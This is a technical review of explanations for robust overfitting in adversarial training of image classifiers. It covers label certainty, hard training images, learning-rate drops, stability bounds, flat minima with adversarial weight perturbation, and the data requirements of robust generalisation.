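### Labels that demand too much certainty

Classifiers normally learn from one-hot labels, which set the target probability to 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, argue that these labels are too certain for some attacked images. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, the right prediction under the worst allowed change is an uncertain one, so a one-hot label acts like a wrong label. They suggest that late in training, the network memorises such labels and becomes less robust on new images.

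Dong and colleagues began by showing that a network has enough capacity to memorise random labels under adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images even when all the labels were random. PGD training did not converge with random labels at first, but it did when they started with the clean loss and shifted gradually to the robust loss.

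Two observations led them from studying what a network can memorise to studying what it does memorise when trained on true labels. Robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should be more appropriate. The same training images also tended to be hard for different networks. When they ranked all the images by robust loss for two independently trained networks, the Kendall rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means identical orders. Neither observation favours the labels over other explanations of robust overfitting, because every rival explanation also implies less overfitting at small budgets, and an image can be hard for reasons other than its label.

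The results of temporal ensembling are better evidence that the training labels contribute to robust overfitting. This method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it, so an image that has long been ambiguous keeps a soft target. On a ResNet-18, it reduced the fall in accuracy under 10-step PGD late in training from 7.7 points to 1.0 and raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59%. Label smoothing, which softens every target slightly, left a fall of 4.8 points. This suggests that it matters which images get soft targets. But temporal ensembling also keeps the network's outputs steady, which could help even if the labels were not the problem.

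### Hard training images

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to the images that are hardest to fit. They averaged each image's robust loss over all training epochs and defined its difficulty score as the share of images with a higher average, counting ties as half. An image harder than 90% of the others scores 0.1, so low scores mean hard images. The easiest CIFAR-10 images in each class look much alike, while the hardest are varied and sometimes ambiguous or mislabelled.

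In the main experiment, ResNet-18s were trained on only 10,000 images, chosen as the easiest, the hardest or at random, with equal numbers from each class. PGD training on the easiest images showed no late decline in robustness. Training on random images produced the usual decline, and training on the hardest images failed and overfitted even more. Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave a useful classifier. A network trained on the full dataset fitted the easy images first. The loss on the hardest tenth fell fastest late in training, while robust test error rose.

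A linear model shows why hard data might be more costly under attack. Let each class form a Gaussian cloud of unit variance in every direction, with its centre at distance r from the midpoint between the classes. For an ℓ2 budget, a linear classifier's robust test error is

P(Z > r·g − ε),

where Z is a standard normal variable and g is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the one that best separates the classes. Liu and colleagues prove that training on harder data, with the two clouds closer together, gives a smaller g. Take test data with r = 2, and suppose that g is 0.8 after training on easy data and 0.5 after training on hard data. Without an attack, the errors are 5.5% and 15.9%, a difference of 10.4 points. At ε = 0.5 they are 13.6% and 30.9%, a difference of 17.3 points. Liu and colleagues state that the difference always grows with the budget, but here it peaks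 at ε = 1.3 and then shrinks, because both classifiers fail on most inputs.

A more serious limitation of the linear theory is that, as in Salehi and Hassibi's analysis, adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training. The result therefore explains why hard data do more damage when an attacker is present, but not why adversarial training in particular should get worse over time.

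For nonlinear models, they prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Apart from a logarithmic factor that lowers it further, the bound is

(γ/128)·√(nm/(cb)), with γ = σ² + h² − C,

for n training images, m inputs per image, b weights and a constant c that describes the data distribution. The term σ² measures how ambiguous the labels are, h measures how much the output varies within the budget, and C is the training error. Harder data, larger budgets and a closer fit all raise the bound. But for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it is below 0.03 if c = 1. The numerical estimates for trained networks, which are upper bounds, ran from about 145,000 for the easiest images to 5.7 million for the hardest. These estimates have the predicted order, but a bound that small cannot explain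 them.

### Removing easy or hard images

The strongest challenge to this explanation comes from Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and removed images according to their current loss. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed high-loss images from epoch 100 onward, but disappeared when they removed low-loss images from the start of training. They concluded that low-loss adversarial examples cause the overfitting.

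The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues also separated images that had a low loss before the learning-rate drop from those whose loss became low afterwards, and the second group caused most of the overfitting. An image that was hard for 100 epochs and easy for the next 100 can still have a high average loss, in which case it would be hard by Liu and colleagues' measure and easy by Yu and colleagues'. This is an inference from the definitions, and checking how far the two groups overlap would test it.

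Removing low-loss images changes the mix of data, but it also limits how closely the network can fit any image, because the network stops learning from an image once its loss falls below the threshold. This limit might prevent overfitting whatever its cause. Yu and colleagues' practical method keeps these images but raises their loss, for example by perturbing the weights, so that the network still learns from the whole dataset.

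### Minimising the clean loss

The robust loss on an image is its clean loss plus an increase that, for small changes to the image, depends on the slope and curvature of the input loss landscape. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, therefore treat adversarial training as ordinary training with an added penalty on slope and curvature. They argue that the ordinary training component causes robust overfitting. As evidence, they report that input gradients follow a similar pattern in ordinary and adversarial training, and that either subtracting the clean loss from the robust loss or penalising the gradients reduces the overfitting.

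A second process makes it worse. As the landscape becomes more curved, the training attack misses more of the increase in loss that a stronger attack would find. To measure this, they divide the increase in loss from the training attack by the increase from 50-step PGD. If the clean loss is 0.2 and the two attacks raise it to 0.8 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.75. When the ratio falls, training penalises slope and curvature less, so both can grow further.

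The second process is easier to accept than the first. Subtracting the clean loss removes some of the pressure to fit the training labels, so it could reduce overfitting just by slowing the fit. The results for TRADES, which includes the clean loss as a separate term, are also inconclusive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the PreAct ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 2.9 points with TRADES and 6.3 with PGD training. On the WideResNet, it fell by 8.6 and 8.1 points respectively.

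### An attacker too weak for the training procedure

Wang and colleagues found that without a learning-rate drop, robust accuracy on both training and test images stayed roughly level until the end of training. Whenever they lowered the rate, overfitting followed, and larger drops made it worse. They describe the level period as a balance between the attacker and the training procedure, which a lower rate upsets by letting the network draw finer decision boundaries around individual images while the attack stays as strong as before.

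To check this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested them on checkpoints from epoch 150 onward. The later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a drop, but most of them correctly after one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm on new images to non-robust features. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like pattter to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. At a lower learning rate, the network can memorise the correct label for this image, and so learns to associate the dog-like pattern with "cat". An attacker can then use this association to make the network classify a new image of a dog as a cat, without adding any cat-like features.

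This mechanism implies that if the network often mistook training images of class A for class B before the drop, it should mistake more test images of class B for class A afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of mistake grew steadily after the drop and stayed close to zero without one. This reversal is the best evidence for their explanation, because none of the others implies it.

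They also varied the strength of the training attack and found that overfitting increased with the budget up to about 10/255, then decreased. They think the network cannot memorise stronger attacks, even at a low learning rate. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a doctoral thesis, likewise lists insufficient attack strength among the causes of overfitting.

ReBAT restores the balance by lowering the learning rate less and keeping the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its weights. When ReBAT was combined with CutMix, extending training from 200 to 500 epochs raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of the PreAct ResNet-18 from 50.22% to 51.32%.

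The early overfitting on SVHN shows that a drop in the learning rate is not essential. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also reports robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a fixed rate of 0.01. The explanation can cover these cases if a low rate, rather than a drop, upsets the balance. But it would then have to predict which rates are too low for a given dataset and attack.

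### Algorithmic stability

Xiao and colleagues analyse the problem using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training changes when one training example changes. If replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on every possible input by at most s, the expected generalisation gap is at most s.

The argument compares two runs of SGD on datasets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. It assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and a learning rate α that is not too large:

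1. Most updates use an example that both datasets share. If the loss were smooth, such an update would not push the two sets of weights further apart.
2. At a kink in the robust loss, the gradient can jump by up to η = 2εL_θx, the gradient scattering of the previous section. A shared update can therefore add up to αη to the distance between the weights.
3. With probability 1/n, the update uses the example that differs. If L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, this adds at most 2αL.
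4. After T updates, the expected distance is at most αT(η + 2L/n). Multiplying by L converts it into a bound on the loss:

robust generalisation gap ≤ LαT(η + 2L/n).

Without an attacker, η = 0 and the bound shrinks as the dataset grows. With an attacker, it has an extra term proportional to the budget and the number of updates. Adding a standard bound on the optimisation error, which falls as training continues, gives a best time to stop:

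T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. For L = 1 and n = 50,000, an η of just 0.01 makes T* about 16 times smaller than in ordinary training.

Xing and colleagues had already applied stability analysis to adversarial training in 2021, using a general result for losses with kinks from *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020). Xiao and colleagues point out that the resulting bound doesn't depend on ε, so it stays large even as ε goes to zero. Their own bound depends on ε, and in their experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. They also derive a version for non-convex losses, with a learning rate that shrinks over time. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the TRADES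 loss has kinks for the same reason as the ordinary robust loss.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the bound to training spread over several computers, or agents, which repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours'. This "diffusion" of weights is unrelated to image-generating diffusion models. For K agents with N examples each, KN replaces n in the bound, and the term in ε stays the same. In a simulation of logistic regression with ten agents and ten examples per agent, the robust gap grew with both ε and T. The gap was smaller when every agent communicated with every other than when the agents worked alone, a difference that does not appear in the bound.

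These upper bounds on the gap can be very loose. With L = 1, η = 0.01, α = 0.01 and 78,000 updates, about 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the extra term is 7.8, while uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3. The extra term also does not shrink with more data, so the theory does not establish whether a larger dataset would close the gap. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the two sets of weights, but only for specially constructed losses, and its extra term grows with √T instead of T.

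Another problem is that when the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound starts to grow ten times more slowly, while the measured gap on CIFAR-10 begins to widen rapidly. The theory is consistent with early stopping and with the effect of small budgets, but it does not explain this rapid widening, which is the most conspicuous feature of the experiments.

### Which explanations fit together

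Three of the explanations can describe stages of one process. Liu and colleagues found that some images are hard to classify robustly at a given budget, yet one-hot labels still train the network towards full confidence on them. The network can fit these images only at a low learning rate, and only by learning associations that make new images easier to attack. This combination also accounts for the peak in overfitting near 10/255, because the hard images may become impossible to fit at larger budgets. If label noise or difficulty were the only cause, we would expect overfitting to keep getting worse as the budget grows.

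This process could cause the growing slope and curvature that Li and Spratling measured in the input loss landscape. If so, minimising the clean loss is part of how the network fits hard images, not a separate cause. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that the weight loss landscape also becomes much sharper during robust overfitting. Stability theory is compatible with all of this and bounds how large the gap can get, but it does not identify which images or features are responsible.

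The success of a remedy does little to show which of these explanations is right. Soft targets, lower weights for hard images, a minimum loss and a smaller learning-rate drop all make it harder for the network to fit its training set closely, so proponents of each explanation can cite the others' methods as support. A more decisive experiment would hold robust training accuracy fixed and vary only which images the network fits.

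## Flat minima and whether they explain the gap

The weight loss landscape becomes much sharper during robust overfitting, at the same time as the robust generalisation gap widens. A popular explanation is that the sharpness causes the gap. If the robust loss on new images has nearly the same shape as the robust loss on the training images, but reaches its minimum at slightly different weights, then training ends a short distance from the best weights for new images. The sharper the minimum, the more this distance raises the robust loss on new images. Testing this explanation requires a measure of flatness that can be compared between networks, and curvature alone can't be compared in this way.

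### Measuring flatness

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. For example, a network with a single unit and output w₂·max(w₁x, 0) outputs 1 when w₁, w₂ and x all equal 1. Raising w₂ by 0.1 raises the output to 1.1. After rescaling, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The output is still 1, but raising w₂ by 0.1 now raises the output to 2, so the same function looks much sharper. The difference disappears if w₂ is raised by 10% instead, because the output then rises to 1.1 in both cases.

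Dinh and colleagues raised this reparameterisation objection in 2017, and it applies to trained networks too. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 was 1,990. Doubling the weights reduced it to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, but neither changed the network's robustness.

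They therefore limit the change to each layer in proportion to that layer's size. If θ_l is the list of weights in layer l and ν_l the change to it, the limit is ‖ν_l‖₂ ≤ ξ‖θ_l‖₂. With ρ(θ) for the robust loss, they define two measures:

- Average-case flatness is E_ν[ρ(θ + ν)] − ρ(θ), the average rise in robust loss over random changes. They use ten random changes with ξ = 0.5.
- Worst-case flatness is max_ν ρ(θ + ν) − ρ(θ), the largest rise that any allowed change causes. They search for it with PGD, with ξ = 0.00075.

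Lower values mean a flatter landscape, despite the measures' names. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 had an average-case value of 1.21 and a worst-case value of 6.48, even though the limit on changes was nearly 700 times smaller for the worst-case measure.

Both measures require a new attack on the images at every θ + ν. Two earlier groups had attacked the images once, at the original weights, and kept the same altered images while they moved the weights. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang argue that this is why those groups failed to link flatness to the gap. An attack computed for the old weights is usually not the worst one for the new weights, so reusing it underestimates the robust loss. The classifier with one weight and loss log(1 + exp(θx)) shows how large the error can be when the attacker can choose any x from −0.2 to 2.2. At θ = −0.1, the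 worst input is −0.2 and the loss is 0.703. If θ moves to 1 and the input stays at −0.2, the loss falls to 0.598, but the worst input is now 2.2, where the loss is 2.305.

### Evidence that flatter networks generalise better

Wu and colleagues first tracked the loss landscape of a single PreAct ResNet-18 through training. Along random directions, it stayed flat until epoch 103, when robust test accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the gap grew. They saw the same pattern with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 budget, and with smoother learning-rate schedules. Stutz and colleagues confirmed the pattern with their two measures. These results are weak evidence about causes, because training error, gradient noise and the network's confidence also change after the learning rate drops.

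Comparing different training methods avoids some of this problem. Wu and colleagues found that early stopping, TRADES, MART (which gives misclassified images more weight) and extra unlabelled images all produced smaller gaps and flatter landscapes than plain PGD training. Stutz and colleagues extended the comparison to many more methods and settings. Robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness (0.87 by rank), but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Networks from RobustBench followed the same trend.

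The third kind of evidence comes from making the landscape flatter on purpose.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu and colleagues, attacks the weights as well as the images. Its objective is min_θ max_v ρ(θ + v), where the change v to each layer may be at most γ times the layer's norm. One training update has four steps:

1. Attack each image in the batch with ten PGD steps at the current weights θ.
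2. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a short way up this gradient, within the limit for each layer. The total change is v.
3. Compute the gradient of the same loss again at θ + v.
4. Return to θ and take the usual SGD step with the new gradient, θ ← θ − η∇ρ(θ + v).

Each image has its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares one weight perturbation, *v*. If the loss has curvature *a* in some direction, moving the weights by *v* in that direction changes the slope by *av*, so the second gradient pushes hardest against sharply curved directions. One gradient ascent step on the weights is enough and adds only about 8% to training time.

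On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. The final checkpoint improved much more, from 44.44% to 54.73%, so AWP mostly removes the decline in robust accuracy late in training. For a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, the best accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. When training also used extra unlabelled images, AWP improved a WideResNet-28-10 by only about half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%.

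Random weight changes work less well than AWP. Wu and colleagues trained networks with random changes of many sizes and found that the landscape became flatter only when the size, γ, was at least 0.6. At γ = 1, it was about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005, but robust test accuracy fell because such large changes prevented the network from fitting even the training images. Two methods can therefore produce similar flatness along random directions but very different robustness.

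Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the same kind of update to the ordinary loss on clean images. It improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some later work found that SAM also makes networks somewhat more robust, even without adversarial examples in training, but flatness alone has not produced strong robustness.

### Networks that fit the training data equally well

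Besides changing flatness, AWP stops the network from fitting its training images closely, as most remedies for robust overfitting do. We can separate the two effects, at least roughly, using the results of Stutz and colleagues. The table lists ten of their networks in order of robust training error. All errors are under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the test error with early stopping.

| Method | Training error | Test error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Test error, early stopping |
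|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Weight averaging | 10.0% | 60.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
| PGD training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| PGD training at 9/255 | 11.1% | 60.9% | 1.33 | 5.84 | 53.8% |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
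| Self-supervision (an added task without labels) | 45.0% | 57.1% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 56.8% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| AutoAugment (stronger data augmentation) | 47.9% | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |

The first four networks fit the training images about equally well. The one trained with label smoothing is by far the flattest of the four, but has the second-highest test error. The last five networks also have similar training errors. Among these, apart from the network with extra images, the flatter ones have higher test errors, from 54.0% at a flatness of 0.49 to 58.6% at 0.28. TRADES is better evidence that flatness helps, because it fits the training images nearly as closely as the first four and is flatter and more robust on test images.

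Much of the overall correlation seems to reflect how closely each network fits its training data. In support of this, early stopping reduces AWP's lead over PGD training from 8.5 percentage points to 1.0. But ten networks are too few to be conclusive, and each test error, measured on 1,000 images, has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

The correlation of 0.85 also concerns robust loss, which depends on confidence as well as on errors. Late in training, the robust test loss in these experiments reached about 4, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 2.3. Above that level, as Stutz and colleagues note, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less confident in its wrong answers. Doubling all of a network's scores changes none of its answers, but it roughly doubles both the loss on images that the network gets confidently wrong and the amount this loss changes when the weights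 change. Higher confidence can therefore raise both robust loss and sharpness. Label smoothing, which discourages confidence, nearly halved average-case sharpness relative to PGD training but lowered test error by only 1.6 points.

### When more flatness does not help

Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of the methods Wu and colleagues first compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy. They attribute this to its low robust training accuracy. They conclude that flatness reduces the gap, but helps on test images only if the network also fits its training data well. Their own method, AWP, has the same limit. At γ = 0.02, it produced its flattest landscape and smallest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

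Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, varied the size of the weight change more widely, up to eight times their standard value. Small changes raised the best robust accuracy a little, and large ones lowered it significantly. They think a network that devotes capacity to withstanding large weight changes must give up some robustness to input changes.

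They then computed the weight change from only some of the images. Using those with a low robust loss eliminated robust overfitting, while using those with a high loss did not prevent it and made the network less robust. This fits the earlier finding that removing low-loss images stops the overfitting, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the flatness of the whole robust loss is what matters.

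One method perturbs the weights only for images whose loss is below a threshold. On a WideResNet, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 58.57% with AWP to 62.87%. Most of this improvement depends on the choice of attack, because accuracy rose only from 55.78% to 56.62% under an attack that maximises differences between scores.

Decentralised training, in which several computers average their weights with their neighbours', provides another counterexample. In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) compared it with centralised training, in which all the computers update one shared set of weights. They prove that decentralised methods escape local minima faster when perturbation budgets are small and batches are large, which favours flatter solutions. At larger budgets, the decentralised networks were sometimes sharper, but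 with large batches they still had higher accuracy, both on clean data and under AutoAttack. Cao and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to optimisation, since centralised SGD reduced the training loss less effectively under strong attacks.

### Why robust networks are sharp

Adversarial training tends to sharpen the weight landscape. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) derive a formula for this in the linear case. With an ℓ2 budget, the robust loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₂)). Moving w at right angles to itself always makes it longer, so the term ε‖w‖₂ curves upward in those directions. At the optimum they consider, the curvature is ε/(2‖w‖₂) in these directions and zero along w. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the curvature from 0.05 to 0.1. Training with random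 noise has no comparable effect, because the curvature then vanishes as the loss approaches its minimum.

The theorem assumes that the gradient is zero for every training example separately. At finite weights this requires y·x = ε·w/‖w‖₂ for each example, so multiplying each example by its label would make them all identical, which is not true of any real dataset. But the conclusion has better support than the theorem. The proof by Liu, Salzmann and colleagues for separable data does not need this condition, and both groups found sharper minima at larger budgets in ResNet-18s. Yamada and colleagues also found larger gaps at larger budgets.

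Sharpness is thus partly a by-product of training for robustness. An ordinarily trained network can be flatter than a robust one and still fail under every attack, so comparing flatness is most informative between networks trained with the same perturbation budget.

### Flatness and confidence

Another version of the flatness hypothesis concerns individual images. In a linear model, changing the input has the same effect on the output as some change in the weights. A loss that barely responds to weight changes should therefore barely respond to an attack. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, apply this reasoning to the last layer of a network, which is linear in the features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute. They measure relative sharpness, the squared norm of the last layer's weights W times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal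 entries. For cross-entropy, it equals

‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j),

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. The sum depends only on confidence. With two classes it is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, whichever class is correct.

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying W by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the network more confident and its loss flatter. The researchers then tracked the loss as a weak attack moved each image in 25 small steps. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Flatness therefore limited the loss near the original image. But rescaling the scores does not change the predictions, so all these networks have the same robust accuracy.

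When a stronger attack with a budget of 8/255 moved the image farther, relative sharpness rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary, and dropped almost to zero as the image reached a region where the network was confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues call this region the "uncanny valley". The result shows that confidence alone can make a landscape flat. It does not contradict the correlations Stutz and colleagues found, because Walter and colleagues used networks with ordinary training and measured the loss at single points instead of the robust loss.

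Walter and colleagues also derived a robustness guarantee from relative sharpness, but it is invalid. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that the proof omits the gradient of the loss. This gradient averages to zero at a minimum of the training loss, but it is usually nonzero for single examples.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. For an example with label 1, moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the guarantee allows. The missing slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the features of test images by 0.1% of their length in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, and the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term.

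A second fault is in the measure itself, which can change even when the classifier stays the same. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the counterexample, the class weights (0, 0.693) and (10, 10.693) define the same classifier, but the second pair has about 446 times the relative sharpness. Subtracting the average of the class weights before computing the measure removes the problem. The problem seems minor in practice, since the uncentred value was at most 12% too high in the ResNets as trained. The measures of Stutz and colleagues have the same weakness in principle, because they allow larger changes to a last-layer weight vector when it is longer.

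Opazo's corrected bound includes the slope and holds for any change to the features. Turning it into a guarantee for images also requires a limit on how fast the features can change with the input.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory offers a more general reason to expect flat solutions to generalise. It bounds the average test loss of networks whose weights come from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The bound includes a penalty for how far Q is from another distribution P, which must not depend on the data. Wu and colleagues take Q to be the trained weights plus Gaussian noise u. If ρ now counts robust errors instead of measuring cross-entropy, the bound on robust test error, averaged over the noise, is

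ρ(θ) + ( E_u[ρ(θ + u)] − ρ(θ) ) + complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the divergence KL(Q‖P) and shrinks as the number of training images n increases. The middle term is a form of average-case flatness, so the theory favours this kind of flatness, which also had the stronger correlation in the experiments. AWP instead limits the worst-case rise in loss, which is at least as large as the average over the same set of weight changes.

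Wu and colleagues make the noise proportional to the norm of the weights, which turns the complexity term into a constant, and then attribute the gap to flatness. But P has noise of the same size, so P now depends on the trained weights, which the theorem doesn't allow without a further correction. The constant is also very large. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and noise whose norm is half that of the weights (comparable to the random changes of Stutz and colleagues), KL(Q‖P) is about 22 million. With n = 50,000, the complexity term is roughly 4√(22,000,000/50,000), or 84, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

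*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) replaces this artificial noise with the randomness of SGD. It models adversarial training as a continuous random process and concludes that robust generalisation improves as the ratio of learning rate to batch size increases. The model uses a constant learning rate, so it does not cover the sudden drop in learning rate after which robust overfitting usually begins.

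### Following the bound through training

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive a bound that changes during training. They treat the weights at each moment as a random draw from a Gaussian cloud, which SGD's noisy updates spread out and the slope of the loss pulls together. Their bound contains the term ½Σ_i λ_iσ_i², where λ_i is the curvature of the robust loss in direction i and σ_i² is the variance of the weights in that direction. This is how much the random spread of the weights raises the training loss. Once the cloud has settled,

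λ_iσ_i² = η·s_i / [ (1 − κ)(2 − ηλ_i/(1 + κ)) ],

where η is the learning rate, s_i is the variance of the gradient noise in direction i, and κ is the strength of the momentum.

The formula requires λ_i to be below 2(1 + κ)/η, because SGD is unstable in directions that curve more sharply. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at a rate of 0.01. A high learning rate thus keeps the network out of sharp regions that it can enter at a lower rate. This might also explain the early overfitting on SVHN, where training started at 0.01.

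Xu and Zhang tracked the 20 largest eigenvalues and the corresponding gradient noise in a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They describe robust overfitting as two successive effects. When the learning rate drops tenfold at epoch 100, curvature and noise hardly change at first, so the variance term shrinks about tenfold and robust test error falls. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest eigenvalues grow about fourfold and the noise about twofold, and the variance term and robust test error both rise again. Algorithmic stability did not explain this sequence, because its bound grows more slowly after the learning rate drops.

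Curvature plays a smaller role in the formula than this description suggests. Far below the stability limit, λ_iσ_i² is about 5ηs_i, which does not depend on λ_i. In a sharper direction, each deviation raises the loss more, but the weights also stay closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel. Curvature matters only as it approaches the limit, and halfway there it doubles λ_iσ_i². Growing gradient noise may therefore account for much of the rise.

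In ordinary training, curvature and noise also grew at a learning rate of 0.01, but both fell almost to zero at 0.001. Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training cannot end in a region that is flat in every direction, because a very low robust training loss requires a few directions of high curvature. AWP kept curvature and noise low but left the training loss high. Xu and Zhang suspect that AWP penalises some useful directions too strongly, and they propose a more selective penalty.

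Their account offers a diagnosis rather than a numerical guarantee. It assumes a Gaussian cloud and a roughly quadratic loss, and covers 20 of about 11 million directions. It also does not easily explain the results after the second drop in the learning rate, at epoch 150. The variance term fell sharply again, but robust test accuracy kept declining. The bound's penalty for a narrow cloud rose at the same time, so the full bound may still be consistent with the decline, but the variance term alone does not track the gap.

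## Why robust generalisation needs more data

Another explanation for the robust generalisation gap is that the training set may be large enough for a network to learn to classify new images, but too small for it to learn to classify them under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They had trained a wide residual network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images they report about 87% accuracy without an attack and only 47% with one. They also trained networks on random subsets of three datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off at much smaller training sets than robust accuracy did.

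### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

To find out whether the need for extra data is unavoidable, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple data model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ* + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The unknown vector θ* has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in magnitude. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

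With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and σ = 4.8, the sign of a single input coordinate predicts the label only about 58% of the time. But a learner can combine all 3,072 coordinates. Given one training example, it can use the linear classifier w = yx, which equals θ* plus noise. On a new example, the margin y·wᵀx averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,300, so the classifier is wrong only about 1% of the time. The noise in w is much larger than θ*, but its direction is random, so it mostly cancels in the sum.

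The noise in w doesn't cancel under attack, because an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and every noisy entry of w adds to this norm whatever its sign. Here ‖w‖₁ is about 12,000, so an attack with ε = 0.25 removes about 3,000 of the average margin of 3,072 and raises the error to roughly one half. Averaging yx over five examples reduces the noise in w and lowers the robust error to about 0.5%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for this method.

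They also prove that no other method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost ½. The proof draws θ* at random and considers what the training data reveal about it:

1. Given the data, the best estimate of θ* is a vector z̄ whose entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)).
2. The largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. If it is no more than ε, the attacker may subtract z̄ from every positive example and add it to every negative one.
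3. To anyone who knows only the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero. No classifier can then do better than chance on average.

A robust classifier exists because the entries of θ* are too large for the attacker to cancel, but the learner has too few examples to find it.

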